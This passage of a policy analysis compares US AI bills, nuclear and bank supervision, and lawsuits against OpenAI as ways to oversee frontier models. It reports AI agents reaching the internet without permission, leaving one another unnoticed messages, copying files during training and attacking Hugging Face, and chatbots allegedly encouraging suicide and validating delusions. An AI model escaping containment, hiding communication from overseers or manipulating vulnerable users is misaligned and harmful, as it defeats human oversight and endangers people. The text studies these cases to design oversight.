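The other bills differ mostly in whether they give officials information, a way to stop a model, or both.

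| Bill | Who learns of trouble | What it reaches | Who can stop a model, and why | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in | Training, internal use and release | Commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | In committee in September |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner, July) | NSA, through testing; incident reports are voluntary | Release | Nobody; the NSA gives advice | Introduced |
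| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Warner, September) | Reportedly an AI Safety Board | Access before release; incident reports | The reported terms concern access and reporting | Blocked on the Senate floor, 29 September |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Federal government, through incident reports | The most advanced systems | Homeland Security Department, for a threat of catastrophic harm | Introduced in July |
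| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | The bill's known duty is to build a shutdown switch | AI that has gone out of control | Companies must have the means to do so | Blocked on the Senate floor, 16 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would oversee the field | Development itself | The law would ban superintelligence outright | Introduced in September |

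A July bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, focuses on testing before release. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before launch, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The agency could recommend changes but not require them. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime." Because the agency could not order a developer to stop, the bill needs no time limit on such orders or process for appealing them.

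The bill text from Sen. Warner's office (2026) covers any model that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition could include a small but dangerous model that falls below the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. It is also much vaguer than that threshold, and a developer might not know that a model qualifies until after testing it.

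In July, a summary from Sen. Warner's office (2026) described incident reporting as voluntary. His September bill would reportedly require it within 30 days, or 72 hours in some cases, and give a new AI Safety Board access to models 45 days before release. GPT-5.6 launched on 26 June, so OpenAI would have had to hand over the model by 5 June under a 21-day rule, or by 12 May under a 45-day rule. The longer period would give testers more time, but developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so officials might test a version that customers never use. Neither rule would catch faults in a model that its developer never plans to release. The American AI Security Act also relies on review, in its case by the NSA.

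Under the House's AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order companies to slow or shut down dangerous systems in an emergency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to obey such an order (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The requirement to build those means fills a gap in the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders depend on a developer being able to find and stop every copy of its model.

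The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest, banning superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pausing advanced AI development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. Supporters can reply that a ban does not depend on officials noticing trouble in time to issue an order. Enforcing it would still require someone to find out whether a model in training had the banned traits, and the developer would usually know first. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Sanders renewed his call for a pause and a ban in early December.

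### The objections of Senators Paul and Cruz

Two of these bills reached the Senate floor in September through requests for unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a recorded vote if no senator objects. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, made such a request for the AI Emergency Button Act, as the bill is named in The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

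Paul said the next day that senators would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the floor. He wanted the Senate to first hear from people in the industry and debate what form regulation should take, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Kennedy said there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to act.

Paul's point about procedure is good. A shutdown law needs careful answers about who gives the order, on what evidence and for how long, and senators cannot amend a bill that passes by unanimous consent unless everyone agrees. But that is a reason to hold hearings soon, and Congress had been discussing AI rules with technology executives since at least 2023.

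On 29 September Warner sought unanimous consent for his own bill, but Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to Warner's office. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner planned to continue but expected Congress to be away until after the November elections. Cruz has generally favoured lighter regulation. His SANDBOX Act of 2025 would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules that hinder them.

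One senator can block such a request, so neither objection shows how a majority of senators would vote. Other senators were working on a compromise at the time. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bipartisan bill could appear within a week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and preempt state laws.

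Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect the Kennedy or Sanders proposals, or a safety bill from Josh Hawley, to advance. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, published six principles for a future law, including mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

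### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from Congress

Seven weeks before the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law. It supports annual outside audits, whistleblower protection and a mandatory evaluation by CAISI before the most capable models reach the public. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and developers would have to publish its findings and their response. The law would also override state laws on the same risks.

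OpenAI would make the evaluation mandatory only after CAISI had enough staff and expertise. Even then, if the centre missed its deadline for lack of people or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore pass the requirement but make it ineffective by failing to fund the centre. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the apparent list of obligations in OpenAI's blueprint is really "a sequence with unstated prerequisites."

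The blueprint's duty to report incidents covers only "deployed models," which would probably have excluded the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI published the blueprint on 2 June, about a week after one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI recognised the danger, since the blueprint proposes periodic outside assessments of powerful models in internal use, but assessments every few months don't adequately replace prompt incident reports.

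Anthropic's proposals have become stricter. In July 2025 it asked for a transparency law that would make the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their tests. By June 2026 Dario Amodei wanted mandatory testing by outsiders, and the company supported a statutory power to block unsafe releases. That power is the main difference between Anthropic's position and that of OpenAI, which would let developers decide whether to release their models. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two positions, since it requires no approval before release but lets the commerce secretary intervene in an emergency.

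### Do large companies gain from regulation?

Critics have long suspected that leading AI companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering."

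The economic argument is that compliance has a fixed cost. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of that on compliance, while one with $20 million would spend half. A large company also has more lawyers to negotiate with regulators and more influence over what counts as good practice.

Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported exemptions for smaller developers. OpenAI's blueprint likewise calls for a law that reduces risk "without locking today's industry structure into law." Both companies have an interest in the outcome, so the details of the rules are better evidence than their stated intentions.

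The critics' argument about cost has little support in the case of the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require annual audits only of companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so the $10 million a year in the example would add at most 3% to that spending. The costliest duties would apply only to companies that have spent $10 billion, and a start-up that builds products on someone else's model would usually have no duties.

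The charge is stronger against two other parts of OpenAI's plan. The plan would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. If evaluators had a long queue, established companies with testing agreements could win government contracts while newcomers waited. Preemption would also spare the leading developers from stricter state laws that apply mainly to them. Evaluation can still be a good idea despite these advantages, but Congress could reduce both by giving every applicant the same deadline and letting states set higher standards.

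## Nuclear plants and large banks as models for oversight

The FRONTIER Act would leave developers to choose and pay the verifiers who check their work. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an anonymous policy paper from November, would put federal examiners inside the companies instead. The US government already does this with nuclear plants and the largest banks, and the paper cites both as models.

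Under the proposal, a group of agencies that includes NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A team of examiners would then work inside each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to its facilities and models and would review safeguards while a model was being built, but only for national security.

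Companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would also need independent tests before deployment, and would have to tell the government about known risks and serious incidents. If they knowingly hid a serious risk, they could owe damages. This is partly a response to *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some lawsuits over designs the government had approved.

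The paper sets no deadline for reporting training faults and gives nobody an express power to stop a run. In that respect it is weaker than three bills before Congress, including a revised FRONTIER Act, that would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Nuclear and bank regulators have long had power to stop dangerous conduct, though they have sometimes been slow to use it.

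### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s, and expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It has normally kept at least two at each site. These resident inspectors can go almost anywhere an employee can, and the company may not warn staff that one is coming. The NRC moves them on after about seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. (These are the rules as they stood in May 2025, when President Trump ordered the commission to revise its regulations.)

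A plant must also keep a log of its own faults, and resident inspectors look through the new entries every day. This may be the most useful feature to copy. In the earlier example of a model copying files during training, an engineer would log the fault and the resident inspector could read the entry the next morning. The company would not first have to decide whether the fault showed "materially increased catastrophic risk," as it does under SB 53.

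For more serious events, the plant must telephone the NRC under a rule known as 10 C.F.R. 50.72.

| Event | Longest delay allowed |
|---|---|
| The plant declares an emergency | 1 hour |
| Staff depart from the plant's licensed safety limits to protect the public | 1 hour |
| A running reactor's protection system shuts it down unexpectedly | 4 hours |
| A main safety barrier is seriously degraded, or a fault could have stopped a safety system from working | 8 hours |

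After the call, the NRC can make the plant keep the line open. The plant must also submit a written report on most such events within 60 days. These deadlines apply even if nobody is hurt, and an operator can recognise most of the events on the list without estimating the chance of a disaster.

An AI version could list events such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, or a safety monitor being off during a test. If the list had included agents taking control of a company system, and the eight-hour deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report it no later than 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The deadline in AI rules would need to run from discovery, though, because an AI incident can be harder to notice than a reactor shutdown. The agents' first message went unnoticed for two weeks.

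The NRC can suspend a plant's licence immediately if safety requires it, and hold the hearing later. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down, about a week after receiving information that operators were sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed closed for about two years. However, the sleeping had gone on for months even though the plant had resident inspectors.

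### The Price-Anderson bargain

Nuclear operators are also liable for accidents, but only up to a limit. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor disaster, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without that cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes insurance a condition of a licence and caps the industry's liability.

Each large plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, these contributions come to about $15 billion. Liability is capped at the total of the insurance and the contributions. Above the cap, victims depend on Congress, which has promised to consider further compensation. In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal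 defences after a sufficiently serious accident, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

The cap is low compared with the cost of the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. An American operator knows that it would not have to pay the full cost of such a disaster, so the law itself creates a judgment-proof problem. Licensing and inspection have to replace the incentive for safety that the cap removes.

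The liability cap is also a subsidy, but economists have struggled to measure it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected the calculation and got about $2.3 million. Estimates of a similar subsidy for AI developers would probably vary even more, because there are decades of operating data for nuclear plants but not for frontier AI.

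Shared liability gives nuclear operators a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to grade each site. A similar liability pool would be harder to build for AI because there are so few frontier developers. Five companies paying $158 million each would raise $790 million, less than the $1 billion of property damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. To match the nuclear pool, each would have to promise $3 billion.

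### Permanent examiners at banks

Federal regulators assign permanent teams to the largest American banks. Examiners can see a bank's records at any time and question its officers under oath. When they find a weakness, they send management a "matter requiring attention," or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent.

Bank examiners' findings are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them. Regulators want bankers to speak frankly, and fear that publishing a warning could start a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. The concern about runs is weaker for AI, because customers might leave a developer after a bad report, but that would not make its model more dangerous. There is still a good case for withholding details that would help an attacker. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its inspection reports, so anyone modeling AI oversight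 on both systems has to choose between confidentiality and publication.

If a bank doesn't fix a problem, regulators can negotiate a private agreement or issue a public order to stop an unsafe practice. They can also fine the bank and remove its executives. In an emergency, they can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once.

In 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until the bank improved its controls. The limit lasted more than seven years. An AI regulator could similarly cap the computing power a developer uses for training until it fixes its monitoring. This would be milder than a shutdown, and customers could keep using existing models.

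### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve reported this in its own review seven weeks later.

The danger was easy to understand. Between 2019 and 2021 the bank tripled in size as technology start-ups deposited their money, much of which it put into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. By the end of the year, the bank's published accounts showed $16 billion of equity and $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it intended to keep to maturity, so having to sell those bonds would wipe out almost all of its equity.

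Supervisors had noticed many of the weaknesses. In November 2021 they issued six findings about whether the bank could raise cash under stress. In 2022 they criticised its board and risk management and downgraded its governance rating. The bank had repeatedly broken its own limits on interest-rate risk. In April 2022 it dealt with one breach by changing its model's assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money in the bank, which lowered the measured risk without changing the bonds it held. AI developers that write their own safety frameworks can also change how they measure a risk instead of reducing it.

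Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find, gathering more evidence when they should have acted. In August 2022 they began drafting an agreement to require improvements, but had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. Barr also blamed a 2018 law that relaxed rules for banks of this size, and a change in the Federal Reserve's culture. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more proof before reaching a conclusion. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded him in 2025, questioned the review's independence and its emphasis on the lighter rules.

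On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. On Thursday depositors withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. California's banking regulator closed the bank that morning.

Market discipline therefore had little effect until depositors' withdrawals destroyed the bank. About 94% of deposits were above the insured limit, so depositors had good reason to check the bank's accounts, which had shown the losses for months. They didn't know about the 31 findings. When they finally reacted, management had no time to fix anything. That weekend the government guaranteed all the deposits, so large depositors at the next troubled bank have less reason to check its accounts.

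### Evidence that supervision reduces risk

One bank's failure can't show whether supervision usually works. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) relies on the fact that each regional Federal Reserve Bank gives most attention to the largest banks in its district. A bank can therefore get more scrutiny than an equally large one elsewhere if the other banks in its district are smaller. The banks that got more scrutiny had lower-risk loans and steadier earnings, without growing more slowly or making less profit.

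John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied the opposite change. In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not go with it. Examinations fell sharply, and the institutions the office oversaw then took more risks and failed more often than comparable ones in other regions.

Evidence about resident nuclear inspectors is weaker. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the two decades after 1980, but the industry also improved its training and began peer reviews in those years. Every plant has resident inspectors, so researchers can't compare plants with and without them.

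The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how resident inspectors can fail. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. Inspectors had seen signs of the leak but had not recognised what they meant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001 for an inspection, but then let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had made that decision largely to spare the owner expense.

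The best experimental evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared Californian businesses that safety officials had chosen at random for inspection with similar businesses they had not chosen. Injuries fell by about 9% at the inspected businesses, with no detectable loss of jobs. Inspectors visited occasionally and looked for familiar hazards such as unguarded machines, so the result is weak evidence of how well an examiner would detect deception by an AI model.

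### Measuring the hazard

The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories largely by how much radioactive material they contain. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but regulators have no comparable way to measure how likely an AI model is to escape human control. The number of operations used in training is a poor substitute.

Developers have tried to build their own scale. Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels loosely on the government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous microbes, according to the company's own account in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The November paper proposes the same model. But Anthropic was still "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for some dangers in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group,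 acknowledged in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that thresholds vary between companies.

Six months therefore looks very optimistic for a complete scale. The Institute for Security and Technology expects agreed tests and certified assessors to take years to develop, and notes that even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. In November a committee of British MPs put defining harms and acceptable risks first in its list of gaps to fill, ahead of the power to stop a model (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026)).

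Proponents can answer that nuclear regulators also started without good measurements. American reactors were producing commercial power by the late 1950s, but the first full study of the probability of a severe accident appeared in 1975. Until then, regulators relied on engineering precautions such as backup cooling and strong containment buildings. For AI, examiners could start by checking that a test environment is sealed and that someone reads the alerts. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on the development process itself.

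*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the risk management of 12 companies, scoring them on 65 criteria adapted partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. But good risk management doesn't prove that a model is safe. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it wants documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full "safety cases," the structured safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star." Its reason is that each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

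### Finding examiners and keeping them independent

Placing ten inspectors at each of five developers would take only 50 people, a small number for a federal agency. But the inspectors would need to understand frontier training, and the companies they inspect could offer them far higher pay. Private auditors will also compete for them. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

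Funding is the easier problem to solve. The NRC spends nearly $1 billion a year and recovers most of it through fees on the companies it regulates, while CAISI receives $10 million. Frontier developers could easily afford similar fees. Examiners also don't all have to be leading researchers. Resident nuclear inspectors are mostly generalists who call in specialists from regional offices. Similarly, an AI examiner who noticed in May that agents were leaving each other messages could have asked why without having a doctorate.

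Federal examiners can also come under pressure from above, a concern that PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) raised about CAISSI. They don't depend on the developer's budget, but they are still subject to the president's priorities. The NRC is formally an independent commission, yet Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

### Keeping up with rapid change

A nuclear plant keeps the same basic design for decades, so an inspector can learn it thoroughly. By contrast, Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after Mythos. A hazard scale that took six months to write could be out of date when published. Proponents can fairly reply that such rapid change favors resident examiners, who see a new training method when staff first try it, whereas a written rule can't cover it until the next revision.

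Supervisors who see a change also have to act on it in time. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors warned about its cash 16 months before the run but still had not finished an agreement when the run began. In the Hugging Face case, about six and a half weeks passed between the first internal sighting of the message board and the attack.

Bank law has one partial remedy for slow regulators. Since 1991, it has required them to restrict a bank automatically when its capital falls below set levels. The rule did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, because the official measure of capital left out the losses on the bank's bonds. An automatic rule for AI would work best if it depended on something simple to observe. For example, it could require a training run to stop whenever its safety monitor had been off for an hour, and allow it to restart only after an examiner agreed.

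## Lawsuits against AI developers

A court normally has to wait for a victim to sue, whereas a bank regulator can step in before anyone has lost money. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their *Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death.

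In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to group 12 wrongful-death cases against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The judge was still planning how to handle them, and the litigation could last for years. In October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

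| Who sued OpenAI | What they allege | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| The Raine family, August 2025 | ChatGPT coached their son to kill himself | Grouped with similar cases in San Francisco |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, December 2025 | ChatGPT fed delusions that led him to kill his mother and himself | A federal judge refused to pause the case in April 2026 |
| Vandana Joshi, May 2026 | ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case |
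| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI deceived the public about safety and sold a defective product | Florida asked for a temporary injunction in September |
| Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, their families and British Columbia | OpenAI shares responsibility for the attack | A judge ordered the gunman's conversations released in December |
| Eight more states, October 2026 | OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety | Filed in eight separate state courts |

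### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence case, a claimant must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused them actual harm. Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but must show that the product was defective when it left the company's control and that the defect caused the harm.

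A design can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or because its dangers outweigh its benefits. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) uses both arguments and adds that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design. It also treats the lack of adequate warnings as a separate defect.

In a product liability suit over a chatbot, a court first has to decide whether the chatbot is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using a mushroom guide to choose what to eat. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in the book. A chatbot's answers resemble the text of a book, but the chatbot's designers also choose how long it keeps people talking, whether it flatters them and when it ends a conversation.

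In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit over the company's chatbot go ahead. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment as a defence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports Joshi's response that free speech can't shield the company's conduct. Her argument looks stronger for choices such as how much to test before release than for the content of a particular answer. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, is a poor fit because ChatGPT writes its own answers.

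### When a user acts on a model's answer

Causation is usually the hardest part of a claim to prove. A claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the company's failure, and that the connection is close enough for a court to hold the company responsible.

In the Raine case, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). His parents have to persuade a jury that the conversations made a decisive or at least substantial difference, but they don't have to prove that he was well before them.

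OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have died whatever ChatGPT wrote, so statistics can't establish whether it caused a particular death. Each case therefore depends on its own evidence, although chat logs give a jury an unusually complete record of what the product told the user and when.

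The second point is difficult because a person chose to act. Courts have traditionally treated a suicide or a deliberate crime as a new cause that ends the responsibility of anyone who contributed earlier. They make an exception when the later act is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. A jury could reasonably apply that exception to a company that knew its chatbot encouraged delusional users and did not fix the fault.

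Victims who never used the product face a further obstacle. Soelberg believed that his mother, Suzanne Adams, was spying on him, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT validated this belief, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams's estate sued separately in state court. She had no contract with OpenAI and no chance to read a warning, and market pressure protects people in that position least. Judge Richard Seeborg let the Soelberg estate's federal case continue alongside the state ones, Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), but he did not decide who was to blame.

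OpenAI argues in the Joshi case that it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). American law generally imposes no duty to control a stranger. California made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person, but a chatbot company has millions of users and no professional relationship with most of them.

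A court can act quickly when a claimant knows who threatens her. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs within days. Her lawyer said the judge ruled in less than one business day.

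Causation would be even harder to prove after a catastrophe. If terrorists used a model, several textbooks and a trained chemist to make a weapon, the victims would have to show that the attack would not have happened without the model. The evidence might be classified or have been lost when the attackers died.

### Internal warnings that surface years later

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose information they would not publish voluntarily. If a case survives early attempts to dismiss it, the claimant can usually demand internal documents and question employees under oath in a stage called discovery. For example, a claimant with a related case could ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over the agents' logs that it did not give Representative Casar.

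Discovery is slow, though. A gunman killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had banned his account in June 2025 and considered alerting the police, but decided the threat did not meet its threshold. In December, ten months after the shooting and about a year and a half after the ban, a U.S. federal judge ordered the company to release his conversations with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that the order would make them public.

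Warnings from senior staff have taken years to emerge. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the board memos accusing Sam Altman of misleading colleagues, including about safety procedures. The Florida Attorney General's complaint quotes the memos from a deposition that became public in November 2025. It also quotes Tasha McCauley, a former director, who testified in May 2026 that by November 2023 the board could not rely on what it was told.

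Both accounts came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company rather than about safety. The public learned of them because Musk had a grievance and could pay for years of litigation. Florida took other examples from journalists, including one from December 2022, when Altman reportedly told directors that a safety panel had approved GPT-4 features that it had not approved. These are allegations, and Altman has described himself as honest. But even if they are all true, a regulator who learned of them in 2026 could do nothing about a model released in 2023.

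Judges often let companies keep documents confidential during a case, and a settlement can keep them confidential permanently. A family that needs money may understandably accept such terms, even if other developers or the public would have learned something from the evidence.

### The suits by nine states

A state attorney general can sue without having been harmed. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, mainly under its law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The state also claimed negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance (harm to the health or comfort of the whole community).

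Florida's consumer law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The state said in its complaint that ChatGPT had millions of users there. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Judges have a lot of discretion over the number of violations and the size of the penalty, so the actual total would probably be much lower.

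In September, a federal judge sent Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida had prepared for a dispute over which court should hear the case by expressly bringing no federal claims.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They allege that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions.

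The states also cite the attack on Hugging Face. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and that count is unusual because it concerns what the company did before release. If it succeeds, a state could punish careless testing without waiting for a reporting law to cover it. Iowa would still have to explain how tests in another state harmed Iowans.

Nine state courts could reach different conclusions, which would be costly for OpenAI and confusing for other developers. But because the cases are separate, one sceptical judge can't end them all, and each is another chance to obtain documents.

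### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida originally asked the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting children's data without parental consent, among other remedies listed in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC. On 28 September it went much further, asking for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues, to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. It also wanted minors in Florida kept off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

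Because OpenAI had called for government limits and announced a pause in training, Florida argued in its motion that the company had publicly endorsed the injunction and had asked the government to "tie them to the mast." Florida also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour. Most of those investigated so far were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company." No ruling on the motion has become public.

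Florida's request for a temporary injunction against OpenAI is the closest any of the lawsuits comes to a power to stop a training run. Florida has a good argument that a court need not wait for another death before it restrains a dangerous practice. But a temporary injunction normally requires a strong chance of winning at trial and a remedy that fits the wrong. A judge could easily order OpenAI to stop calling ChatGPT safe in Florida. Halting research in California because of misleading advertisements in Florida would be a much bigger step, and OpenAI would argue that one state can't control work done in another.

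Even a willing judge would have trouble supervising the order. Someone would have to decide which guardrails were good enough and whether a new version counted as a new model. The court could appoint an outside expert, who would do much the same job as the resident examiners in the November policy paper, but for only one company.

### Why a near miss gives nobody a claim

In the earlier example of a model copying files during training, the company may have been reckless. But nobody has been hurt, so no private person has a claim, and the people who were in danger probably don't know it.

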